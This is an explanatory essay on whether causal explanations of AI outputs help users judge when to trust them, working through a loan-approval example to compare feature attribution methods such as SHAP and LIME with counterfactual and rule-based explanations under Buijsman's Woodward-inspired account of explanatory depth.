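# Causal explanations of AI systems and the competence of their users

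## The question, and what a causal model is

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to the people who rely on them. Its best-known tools are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to one output. Some researchers prefer to build explanations with the tools of causal inference, the study of how changing one thing would affect others. It is unknown whether this helps users. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) cited three works of this kind and said that such techniques "have yet to be tested empirically" as a support for metacognitive competence, meaning a user's ability to tell when their own judgement or the AI's output is likely to be wrong, and to act on that.

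The three works are Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018, usually cited as 2019, the year of its conference publication), Buijsman's *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (2022), and Millière and Buckner's book chapter *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They have less in common than being cited together suggests, and anyone who wants to run the missing test has to know what each of them offers.

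The gap matters to anyone who takes advice from an AI system. A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis, or a judge who receives a risk estimate before a parole hearing, has to decide whether to accept it or check it. Buijsman and colleagues compare this with other equipment that can fail. A radiologist who sees a patient stop holding their breath during an MRI scan pauses the scan because the image will be inaccurate. Pilots memorise what to do when an indicator lights up. Most AI systems lack such signals. An image classifier that relies on colour and texture may label some other bright yellow object a banana, and nothing on the screen distinguishes that output from a correct one. Confidence ratings are a poor substitute, since small changes to an input can produce a wildly wrong output with a high rating. Users have only general claims about the system's reliability to go on, and some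 ignore good advice while others follow bad advice.

Buijsman and colleagues concluded that the explanation techniques now in common use do not solve this problem, and recommended other measures, such as a warning when an input looks unlike the system's training data. But they based that conclusion on current techniques and said that better explanations could still help. Causal explanations are the obvious candidates.

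### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, stating how the other variables fix its value. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, gives a small example about a bank, which he adapted from earlier work on loan refusals. It has five variables: an applicant's income, their initial deposit, their savings, whether they have a safety deposit box at the bank, and whether the bank grants them a loan. Three equations connect them:

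- savings = 0.3 × income + initial deposit
- box = yes if savings are above 1,000,000, and no otherwise
- loan = granted if income + 5 × savings − 225,000 is above 0, and refused otherwise

We can call the quantity in the last equation the score. Income and the initial deposit depend on nothing else in the model. Their values come from outside factors, such as the applicant's job and history. The formal definition represents these factors with one "exogenous" variable for income and another for the deposit, and the equation for each copies the value of its exogenous variable. A complete set of exogenous values is called a context. Once the context is fixed, the equations determine all the other values in turn, provided that no variable depends on itself, even indirectly. Beckers considers only models that meet this condition.

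An applicant with an income of 75,000 and an initial deposit of 2,500 has savings of 22,500 + 2,500 = 25,000, so they have no box. Their score is 75,000 + 125,000 − 225,000 = −25,000, and the bank refuses the loan.

In a causal model, the savings equation runs only one way, from income to savings. If income goes up, savings go up, but if the applicant wins a lottery and pays the prize into their savings account, their income stays the same. The equals sign is a little misleading because in ordinary algebra one could rearrange the equation and solve it for income.

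The notion of an intervention makes this direction precise. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, replacing that variable's equation and leaving the others unchanged. Suppose somebody sets the applicant's savings to 45,001. That value replaces the savings equation. Income is still 75,000 and the loan equation still holds, so the bank now grants the loan. It would do so for anyone with those savings, because 5 × 45,001 is 225,005, which makes the score income plus 5, and that is above 0 even for a person who earns nothing.

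The safety deposit box example shows why setting a value differs from observing it. Under the bank's ordinary equations, every customer with a box has savings above 1,000,000. Five times that is more than 5,000,000, far over the 225,000 that the score subtracts, so every such customer gets a loan. Someone who knew only that an applicant had a box could therefore always correctly predict approval. Now suppose the applicant with 25,000 in savings rents a box. This is an intervention, which replaces the box equation with "box = yes". The loan equation does not contain the box and savings are still 25,000, so the score is still −25,000 and the bank still refuses. Beckers calls it absurd to recommend a box to someone who wants a loan, and in the model the recommendation fails because renting a box does not increase the applicant's savings.

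In the usual notation, the probability of a loan given that one sees a box is P(loan | box = yes), which is 1 in this example. The probability of a loan given that someone sets the box is P(loan | do(box = yes)). Since the box affects nothing, the second number is the share of all applicants who would have got the loan anyway. Bank records alone could not show the difference, however many there were, because they contain only people who took a box for the ordinary reason.

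There is a further kind of question, about a particular case that has already happened. Would this applicant have got the loan if their income had been higher? That is a counterfactual. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for putting causal models at the centre of explainable AI, describes the standard way to answer it, which takes three steps:

1. Work back from the observed facts to the outside values. Savings of 25,000 on an income of 75,000 imply an initial deposit of 2,500.
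2. Make the hypothetical change by intervention, here on income.
3. Run the equations forward again with the outside values from step 1.

With an initial deposit of 2,500, the score becomes income + 5 × (0.3 × income + 2,500) − 225,000, or 2.5 × income − 212,500. This reaches 0 at an income of 85,000, so the applicant would have got the loan with an income just over that. Working back to the applicant's own initial deposit is essential, because the same calculation gives a threshold of 90,000 for someone with no initial deposit. A table of averages over all applicants would not give the right figure for either person.

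Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework most of this literature uses, ranks observation, intervention and counterfactual as successive rungs of a ladder. Beckers notes that standard machine-learning models are optimised only for the lowest rung. They predict new observations from earlier ones.

### What a causal explanation can be about

Now suppose that an adviser who helps people apply for loans uses an AI, a machine-learning model, to forecast the bank's decisions. Its developers trained it on the bank's records, and it learned to output "granted" for any applicant who has a box, whatever the other inputs are. Beckers mentions such a shortcut as a possibility. We assume that the AI computes the bank's score correctly for everyone else. It forecasts every decision in the data correctly, because nobody in the data has both a box and small savings.

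If the box changes from "no" to "yes" for the applicant with 25,000 in savings, the AI's output changes to "granted", but the bank's decision stays "refused". Both are correct causal answers to the question of what happens when the box changes, but they concern different systems. A causal explanation describes how an outcome would change under interventions, so it is incomplete until we know what the interventions act on.

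Interventions can be made on the AI's inputs. Buijsman's 2022 paper is about these, and it takes its idea of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward. On Woodward's account, x causes y if an intervention that changes x would also change y, and an explanation has to show how y depends on x. Buijsman applies this to an algorithm's inputs and outputs, and says explicitly that the causes he means have nothing to do with the real-world phenomenon the algorithm predicts. They may even run in the opposite direction. He uses a stock example from philosophy, in which a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the other way round. If an algorithm calculates the height of flagpoles from their shadows and the angle of the sun, however, the shadow's length is a cause of the algorithm's output. Interventions of this kind are easy to make, since one only has to type in a different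 number and look at the output.

Interventions can also target the AI's internal parts, which are Millière and Buckner's subject. A neural network computes its output through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Karimi treats the network itself as a causal model, with the layers and the output as the variables and the particular input as the context. An intervention then means overwriting some activations during a computation. In a common version, activation patching, researchers first run a language model on the text "The capital of France is" and store its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which it normally continues with "Berlin", but replace one component's activations with the stored ones from the France run. If the output changes to "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses to produce its answer. Millière and Buckner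 prefer intervening to methods that only detect information inside a network, because activations can contain information that makes no difference to the output.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that, in one sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, since every operation is in the code and can be traced. But a list of billions of equations does not answer the questions people ask. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives examples of these questions, such as whether a model treats all groups fairly or whether it is safe to deploy. Research on a model's internal parts is therefore largely a search for a coarser description that is still true.

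Finally, the interventions can be on the target system, the part of the world that the AI makes predictions about. In the example, that is the bank and its customers. Beckers's 2022 paper is about interventions of this kind. It is not the paper he wrote with Halpern, nor one of the three that the 2025 remark cites. Beckers goes beyond the AI because people act in the world, where changing one feature may change another. The refused applicant in the example has no box, so the adviser's AI computes the ordinary score. If one raises the income figure on the AI's input form and leaves savings at 25,000, the output changes to "granted" at just over 100,000. If the applicant's actual income goes up, savings rise with it, and just over 85,000 is enough. An applicant who took the first figure as advice would aim 15,000 too high.

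The better answer requires somebody to know the causal model of the target system. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic model, and admits that fully specified causal models are notoriously hard to come by. Such a model is easy to specify for a bank with three equations, but not for a hospital patient.

The literature has no settled names for these distinctions, so it is easy to misread. *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, a thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses "internally causal" for methods that trace the direct effect of input features on the output. Despite the name, this category covers the methods in Buijsman's account, not activation patching. The thesis uses "externally causal" for methods that trace the effect of real-world concepts on the output. Karimi divides the field into questions about the data, the model and single decisions, and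 puts "How can I change my loan rejection?" under decisions, but that classification does not determine whether the answer should be 100,000 or 85,000.

Beckers and Halpern's paper fits under none of these headings. It is about when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one, for instance when a political scientist may describe an election in terms of groups of voters instead of individuals. The paper gives a series of formal criteria for this, each stricter than the last, but none of them produces an explanation of an AI output that could be shown to a user. The paper is indirectly relevant because researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the same idea, called causal abstraction, to check whether a readable account of a network is true to what the network does. An experiment with users could test explanations that pass such a check, but not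 the check itself.

That leaves the 2025 remark with two works about explaining an AI. One covers the AI's inputs and outputs, the other covers its internal parts, and neither covers the target system. This matters for metacognitive competence. Suppose the bank starts giving every new customer a free safety deposit box. The adviser's AI will begin to forecast loans that the bank then refuses, and the adviser won't be able to foresee these errors from the AI's perfect record. A causal explanation of the AI would show that its output depends on whether a customer has a box. To conclude that the output is probably wrong, the adviser must also know that the bank's decision doesn't depend on this, which they can learn only from their own experience or from a causal model of the bank.

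## What feature attribution tells a user and what it leaves out

Suppose the adviser's AI forecasts a refusal for the applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000, and the adviser wants to know why. The usual explanation software will produce a feature attribution, typically a bar chart with one bar per input. The meaning of the bars depends on the method used, and the three best-known methods measure different things.

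### How the methods work

Saliency maps are the earliest of the three. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented them for image classifiers. For each pixel, the software computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly. It then highlights the areas where the gradient is large. The same calculation works for a table of numbers. In the loan example, each extra unit of income adds 1 to the score and each extra unit of savings adds 5, so the gradients are 1 and 5.

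Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any classifier, even one that can only be run and not opened up. It has four steps:

1. Describe the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photo.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some parts removed at random.
3. Run the AI on every copy.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most. The weights are the attribution.

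A feature attribution can fit the AI's behaviour poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". No list of patches could explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. If the AI's output is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will describe it well.

SHAP is the method of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Imagine that the AI's inputs start out unknown and somebody reveals them one at a time. Each revelation moves the output one would expect. A feature's score is the average of these moves over all possible orders:

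φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the score of feature i, and n is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the output to expect from knowing only the features in S. The second bracket is therefore the difference that i makes when added to S.
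- The exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the AI's actual output and its baseline output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the AI changes so that the feature contributes more.

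An unknown feature needs some stand-in value. Let it come from a baseline customer with an income of 90,000 and savings of 30,000, whose score is +15,000. There are then four cases:

| Known features | Income used | Savings used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| income | 75,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| savings | 90,000 | 25,000 | −10,000 |
| both | 75,000 | 25,000 | −25,000 |

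With two features, each order has a weight of one half. Revealing income lowers the score by 15,000 whether it comes first or second, so income gets −15,000. Savings get −25,000 in the same way.

### What the adviser can read from the scores

A user can learn from these numbers that the applicant's score is 40,000 below the baseline customer's, that both features lower it, and that savings account for the larger part of the difference.

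But the attributions don't give the income at which the forecast would change. Suppose a second AI works like the first, except that it counts income only up to 90,000. Every number in the table stays the same, so the adviser would see the same chart for both AIs, with attributions of −15,000 and −25,000. Yet typing in an income just over 100,000 changes the first AI's forecast to "granted", while no income is high enough to change the second's, because the score of someone with savings of 25,000 can never exceed −10,000. The attributions also don't give the effect of a smaller change, such as an extra 5,000 of income, unless the adviser already knows that the AI's score is a linear function of its inputs.

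The attribution for the safety deposit box is more misleading. It is zero because neither the applicant nor the baseline customer has one. Yet this AI uses having a box as a shortcut, and recording that the applicant has one is enough to change its output.

The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline, which the chart usually doesn't show. A colleague of the applicant earns 92,000, has savings of 27,600 and got the loan. With this colleague as the baseline, the attributions are −17,000 for income and −13,000 for savings, so income now matters more. A neighbour who also got the loan earns 75,000 and has savings of 31,000. With the neighbour as the baseline, the attributions are 0 for income and −30,000 for savings. The colleague and the neighbour both have a score of +5,000. Both comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions, and the applicant may have had either in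 mind. Buijsman objects that LIME and SHAP do not let users specify this contrast and often use the AI's average output instead. A developer can choose another baseline for SHAP, but that doesn't help somebody who sees only the finished chart.

### Which customers to average over

SHAP usually averages over many customers from the training data instead of using a single baseline customer. When a calculation uses the applicant's income but not their savings, it can average over the savings of people with that income or over everyone's savings. The first method gives conditional Shapley values, and the second gives interventional Shapley values.

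Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using conditional values. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them by filling in missing inputs with values from the whole dataset. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that this approximation, which gives interventional values, is right and the conditional definition is wrong. In its example, two inputs are always equal in the data, and the model copies the first and ignores the second. Conditional values give the ignored input half the credit, because knowing it reveals the other input, while interventional values give it none.

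The difference matters for the adviser. Suppose a second AI lacks the shortcut and computes the bank's score for everyone. Both AIs make the same forecast for every customer in the bank's records. Conditional values depend only on combinations of inputs that occur in those records, so they are identical for the two AIs and cannot reveal the shortcut. Interventional values also depend on combinations missing from the records, such as a box with small savings, where the AIs differ.

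Critics object that these combinations may be impossible in reality, and that an AI's output on inputs unlike anything in its training may be meaningless. Janzing and colleagues reply, in effect, that the question concerns the algorithm, whose inputs anyone can set at will. In their experiments on linear models, interventional values also came much closer to the true contributions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they calculated the true contributions with the same formula that interventional values reduce to in a linear model. The better argument is that advisers will encounter the "impossible" combinations in practice once the bank starts giving away boxes.

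Averaging still hardly helps with this applicant. If a forecast of "granted" counts as 1 and "refused" as 0, and one customer in a hundred has a box, then the interventional score of the applicant's missing box is at most 0.005 in size, even though ticking the box would change the output from 0 to 1.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in PNAS in 2024, that cases like the AI that stops counting income at 90,000 always exist for a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the AI's output is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated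 Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input.

A user who sees only the attribution may try to decide between two hypotheses about the AI's behaviour near the input, for instance that its output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the user's chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is their chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. By the theorem, specificity can never exceed 1 minus sensitivity, so the user can do no better by these measures than by tossing a coin.

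The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, which is nearly always so. It also requires the AI to come from a family of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with suitable bends further away, as neural networks of moderate size are. The proof relies on those bends. For example, an AI could lower the score as income rises from 75,000 to 80,000, raise it enough to compensate before 90,000, and still get an attribution of −15,000 for income.

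This is a worst-case result, and networks trained on real data might rarely behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to chance. I think these experiments weaken the case for feature attribution more than the theorem does, though they concern small changes to one feature at a time.

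Feature attribution scores are still reliable if the AI is linear, and gradients are reliable for tiny changes. One can also always run the AI many times on altered inputs and see how its output changes. Suppose one wants to check whether an AI responds to any of ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of real dependences with no false alarms, provided the output never changes too steeply. That is a reasonable number, since Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 runs per explanation in some of their LIME experiments. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together.

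According to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), scores for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions when the features in one group are correlated, whereas scores for whole groups can.

Running the AI on changed inputs is an intervention, and Buijsman's account requires evidence from interventions. He considers feature attributions incomplete explanations because they show which inputs matter but not how.

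### Attempts to make attribution causal

Some researchers have tried to repair attribution by building causal knowledge into it. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps Shapley's formula but changes the meaning of v(S), so that setting a feature also changes whatever it affects in the target system. Lowering an applicant's income, for example, also lowers their savings, so some of the effect of the lower savings should be attributed to income.

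In the loan example, if the initial deposit stays at the baseline customer's 3,000, setting income to 75,000 now lowers savings to 25,500, and the score becomes −22,500 instead of 0. The other three rows of the table don't change. Income lowers the score by 37,500 if it comes first and by 15,000 if it comes second. The average is −26,250, which leaves −13,750 for savings, so income now ranks above savings, the reverse of the earlier order. Heskes and colleagues' method can also split income's share into a direct effect of −15,000 and an indirect effect, through savings, of −11,250.

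The paper that introduced causal Shapley values illustrates them with a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted similar numbers for a day in October and a day in December 2012, both at about 13 degrees. Ordinary interventional Shapley values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also give credit to the season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

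The drawback is that somebody has to supply causal knowledge. Heskes and colleagues show that causal models that fit the same data equally well can lead to different scores, so data alone are not enough to determine the scores. Their method needs only a rough causal ordering, for example that the season affects the weather and not the reverse. They did not test the scores on users and called for studies that would. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a recent paper in the same line of research, states in its subtitle that measuring the importance of several features "needs causal context".

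Causal Shapley values divide credit among features better, but that is still all they do. The AI that stops counting income at 90,000 also gets −26,250 and −13,750, and the adviser still can't work out the approval threshold from them.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, departed further from Shapley's formula. They treated the AI itself as the causal model and derived two measures from the theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused an outcome in a particular case. A feature's necessity is how often changing it alone changes the output. Its sufficiency is how far keeping it fixed preserves the output while the other features vary. Like most work on attribution, they assumed that any input can change without affecting the others, so the interventions are only on the AI's inputs.

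For the refused applicant, raising income alone above 100,000, raising savings alone above 30,000, or ticking the box changes the AI's forecast. A score based on necessity would put the box on the chart, whereas SHAP gave it a score of zero or almost zero.

Mothilal and colleagues then checked whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. They used three datasets about income and credit, and computer-generated counterfactual examples for 200 cases from each. On the German credit data, which have 20 features, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three altered the output almost every time. This comparison is a little unfair, since it sets one feature against seventeen, but it does show that a high ranking is a poor guide to what would change a decision. Sufficiency was near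 zero on two of the datasets and below 20% in most tests on the third, even for a loan grade that dominated the predictions. Higher-ranked features did still tend to be more necessary than lower-ranked ones.

The disagreements grew with the number of features. For a model that predicts hospital admissions from 222 inputs, LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third altered the prediction almost twice as often as changing the one it ranked first. Someone who saw only LIME's ranking would have thought the model made little use of patients' demographic details, but the other methods suggested that it did use them.

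There is no sharp border between attribution and causal explanation. Interventional Shapley values are already based on interventions on the AI's inputs. They count as attribution because the software averages the results into one number per feature and discards the individual results.

### Why people still use it

Attribution is easy to produce. In 2016, LIME could explain a prediction by a model made of a thousand decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, though a large image classifier took about ten minutes. Ordinary attribution also doesn't need a causal model of the target system, and hardly anyone has one. Beckers wants causal models for advice about actions, but accepts attribution as appropriate for questions about the AI's own behaviour.

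Feature attribution is most useful for catching an AI that relies on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. They also trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Twelve of 27 graduate students suspected that it relied on snow before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards. This was close to the easiest possible test, because the researchers had deliberately built a bad classifier and the students had all studied machine learning. Still, the students could see that something was wrong without a threshold or a precise effect size. Buijsman makes the same point about a classifier that recognises a fish called the tench by the fingers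 of the angler holding it.

The adviser could also catch the shortcut this way, but only by looking at customers who have a box. For them, interventional Shapley values give the box exactly as much credit as savings, which an adviser who knows how the bank works would find odd. The refused applicant's chart shows almost no trace of the shortcut.

### Attribution for language models

With a language model, the features are usually words or sentences of the prompt, and the output is text. Researchers mostly test attributions by removing the highest-scoring passages and measuring how much the answer changes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that removing these passages has a limited effect, because the model can replace the missing information with what it learned in training. A small change may therefore mean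 either that the attribution was wrong or that the model could produce the answer without those passages.

The measures themselves are in dispute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the output, a test that complete methods pass automatically. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that an existing test can favour one method over another merely because their scores have different averages. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating such explanations as an open problem, with conclusions that vary by task and model.

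Attribution methods are improving on tests that alter the input and measure how the output changes, though the value of these measures is uncertain. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence through a model's reasoning instead of scoring the prompt in one step. On two such measures, it beat ordinary attribution in all 40 comparisons across two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average.

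*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of interventions, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. By this standard, gradients fail because they describe only tiny changes, and methods that remove text fail because the model never learned to handle the resulting gaps.

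*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a direct test of this kind, comparing SHAP scores for 116 of a language model's internal features with the effects of changing those features. The scores had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, but no detectable correlation with their direction, up or down. The weights of a simple linear classifier reached a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

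## Buijsman's definition of explanation and of explanatory depth

Under the definition that Buijsman proposed in 2022, an explanation must give a rule for how the output depends on the inputs, and the rule must be right about at least one case in which the output is different. The refused applicant's chart does not explain the forecast under this definition, because it does not show the adviser at what income the forecast would change.

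### Woodward's conditions and the version for algorithms

The definition comes from Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Suppose somebody wants to explain why a variable Y has the value y. On Woodward's account they need a generalisation G, which relates changes in X (one variable or several) to changes in Y, and a statement that X in fact has the value x. Three conditions apply:

1. The generalisation, the statement about X and the fact to be explained are all at least approximately true.
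2. According to G, Y takes the value y if an intervention sets X to x.
3. Some intervention that changes X to another value, x′, would change Y to another value, y′, and G gives y′ correctly.

For an algorithm b that received the input X₁, Buijsman turns this into two requirements:

- G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε
- For at least one other input X₂, G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε, and b(X₂) differs from b(X₁).

Here ε is a margin of error chosen in advance. If the algorithm has only two possible outputs, the margin is irrelevant.

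The adviser's AI forecasts approval if the customer has a box or if income + 5 × savings is above 225,000, and refusal otherwise. This rule meets both requirements. It gives "refused" for the applicant and "granted" for the same person with an income of 101,000, as the AI does.

Much worse rules also meet the definition. "The AI forecasts approval for incomes above 100,000 and refusal for all others" is right about the same two inputs, but wrong about a customer who earns 60,000 and has savings of 40,000. Buijsman accepts this. The definition sets a minimum, and his account of depth is supposed to distinguish good rules from bad ones.

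Read literally, though, the formula allows some rules that Woodward's conditions exclude. For example, if an AI lacks the shortcut and ignores the box, the rule "customers with a box get a loan and others don't" still matches its output for the refused applicant and for a customer who has a box and savings of 1,100,000. But the outputs differ because the two customers have different savings. Woodward's third condition excludes the rule, because intervening on the box alone would leave this AI's output at "refused".

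Numerical outputs cause a similar problem. If the AI displayed its score and ε were 1,000, the "rule" that every score is −25,000 would be within ε of the scores for incomes of 75,000 and 75,500, even though those scores differ. Both problems are easy to fix by requiring that X₁ and X₂ differ only in the variables the rule mentions and that ε be less than half the difference between the two outputs.

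Others had already brought Woodward's account to AI. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) argues that measures of association are symmetric and can't be used to answer questions about interventions, and proposes building causal models of an algorithm's behaviour instead. Watson and Floridi developed a formal framework that treats explanation as a game. Unlike them, Buijsman does not restrict himself to explanations of single outputs, and he lets one explanation cover several AIs.

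### Is one counterfactual enough?

The main rival to this definition is the counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of telling a refused applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. This gives the applicant a second case with a different result, but no rule. It is convenient for developers because searching for such a case is a well-defined computing task, unlike searching for a good rule.

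Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains something only if it suggests a rule. Suppose a baseball breaks a window and someone asks why. One answer is that the window would have survived a slower ball. A better answer adds that glass breaks when objects hit it above a certain speed. He thinks the first answer works only because people fill in this rule themselves. To show this, he offers another true counterfactual, that the window would have survived if the Earth had had a certain larger mass. The ball would have dropped to the ground before reaching the window, but the answer explains nothing until people think of gravity.

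With loans, people easily assume a rule, and it may be the wrong one. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021), which also starts from Woodward, gives the example of a Mr Jones who learns that a salary of $35,000 would have changed his result. The system may have ignored his salary below that figure, or it might have accepted $34,000 if he had also enrolled on an MBA. The adviser has the same difficulty, because an AI with a fixed minimum income of 100,000 would give the refused applicant the same counterfactual about income as the adviser's AI. But for the next customer, who has savings of 20,000 and no box, the adviser's AI requires an income above 125,000.

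Buijsman argues that software that filters out far-fetched counterfactuals, like the heavier Earth, would still leave some baffling ones. His example is a photo of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel. An image classifier labelled it "banana", but labelled the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The change is small and the picture is natural, yet the counterfactual sounds arbitrary. The example is not ideal for his purpose, because anyone who knows that classifiers rely on colour will find the counterfactual revealing. Buijsman himself derives a rule about yellow from the picture, though this fits his claim that the value of a counterfactual lies in the rule it suggests.

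However, the claim fails as a point about the definition, because a lone counterfactual is already an explanation by Buijsman's own formula, though a very shallow one. He allows G to be a bare table of inputs and outputs. A table with two rows, "refused at 75,000" and "granted at 100,001", meets both of his requirements and contains exactly the same information as the counterfactual. His argument works better as a claim about depth, namely that a person who has only the counterfactual can answer hardly any further questions.

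Sometimes people have no further questions. If changing only an applicant's recorded race would have reversed a refusal, the applicant can contest the decision without knowing the general rule. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare a simplified model of an AI to a "do it yourself kit" that lets a trained practitioner work out answers to what-if questions. They consider this valuable, but suspect that giving people such models as explanations is harder than it needs to be. A ready-made answer is probably better for the applicant, who asks once, while the adviser has more use for the kit because she sees new customers every day.

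Buijsman also cites user studies. In one, by van der Waa and colleagues, counterfactual examples did not help people predict a system's output, though rules didn't either.

Researchers are still developing lone counterfactuals, now for generative AI. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) looks for the elements of a prompt that cause a language model's output to have some measurable property. The paper claims only that its explanations are correct and treats their usefulness to a particular person as a separate matter. Buijsman's objection concerns usefulness, since the counterfactual about the Earth's mass is also correct.

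### Rules without a contrast

A rule can also be a poor explanation. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) defined an explanation as a rule that predicts an AI's response to certain inputs. Their example is the rule that a classifier answers "robin" for exactly the pictures in the set of robin pictures. Buijsman compares this to answering a child who asks "Why is that a robin?" with a long list of robin sightings. A better answer is that the bird has a distinctive red breast. This also implies that a bird without one would have a different name.

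He concludes that the robin rule fails because it contains no counterfactual cases. This is doubtful, because a rule with the word "exactly" does cover other pictures: it implies that the classifier won't answer "robin" for them. The rule fails because it describes the inputs only by the category that the classifier is meant to detect. The adviser could likewise say that the AI forecasts approval for exactly those customers whom the bank approves. This is true of everyone in the records, but it doesn't show that the box matters.

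Some rules lack a contrast. For example, the rule "The AI forecasts refusal for anyone without a box who earns less than 80,000 and has savings below 28,000" is true and covers the applicant, but it doesn't describe anyone who would be approved.

LORE, a tool by Guidotti and colleagues, adds counterfactuals to a rule of this kind. In Buijsman's example, it reports that the AI refuses clerks under 26 who have an income of 800 and no car, and separately that an income above 900 would lead to approval. He rejects this as a full explanation because no single rule covers both cases, and a user can't tell what happens between 800 and 900. But when a method extracts a whole set of rules from an AI, he accepts that one rule may cover the actual case and another the contrast. By that standard LORE's output should also count as a full explanation, and the gap between 800 and 900 only makes it shallower.

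Saliency maps and other feature attributions fail more clearly. Buijsman puts partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of one input, in the same group. That seems too strict. A curve of the AI's output against income for this applicant, with savings and the box held fixed, would meet his definition. An averaged curve falls short only because it doesn't describe any particular applicant.

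He recommends that every explanation include both contrasts, the one between inputs and the one between outputs. For the applicant, an income of 75,000 rather than 101,000 explains why the AI forecasts refusal rather than approval. When there are more than two possible outputs, he suggests that users might choose the alternative output themselves. Their choice affects which variables belong in the explanation. "The picture is mostly yellow" may explain why a classifier answered "banana" rather than "shovel", but not why it answered "banana" rather than "lemon".

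### What makes an explanation deep

The philosophers Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) hold that an explanation is deeper if its generalisation answers more what-if questions. One can compare two generalisations by the range of cases over which they hold, or by their accuracy within that range. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (2019) summarises the account this way and argues that the account misses a further aspect of depth.

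A case from medicine shows why depth can matter. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, recount that the British navy gave its sailors a daily ration of lemons from 1797, because a trial by the surgeon James Lind had shown that lemons work against scurvy. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures: people had boiled the juice, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. "Lemons cure scurvy" was right in the ordinary case, but only the deeper generalisation allowed people to tell when the cure would not work. Similarly, the adviser may know that an AI has always been right so far without being able to tell when it would fail.

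Buijsman proposes several marks by which to recognise a deeper explanation of an AI.

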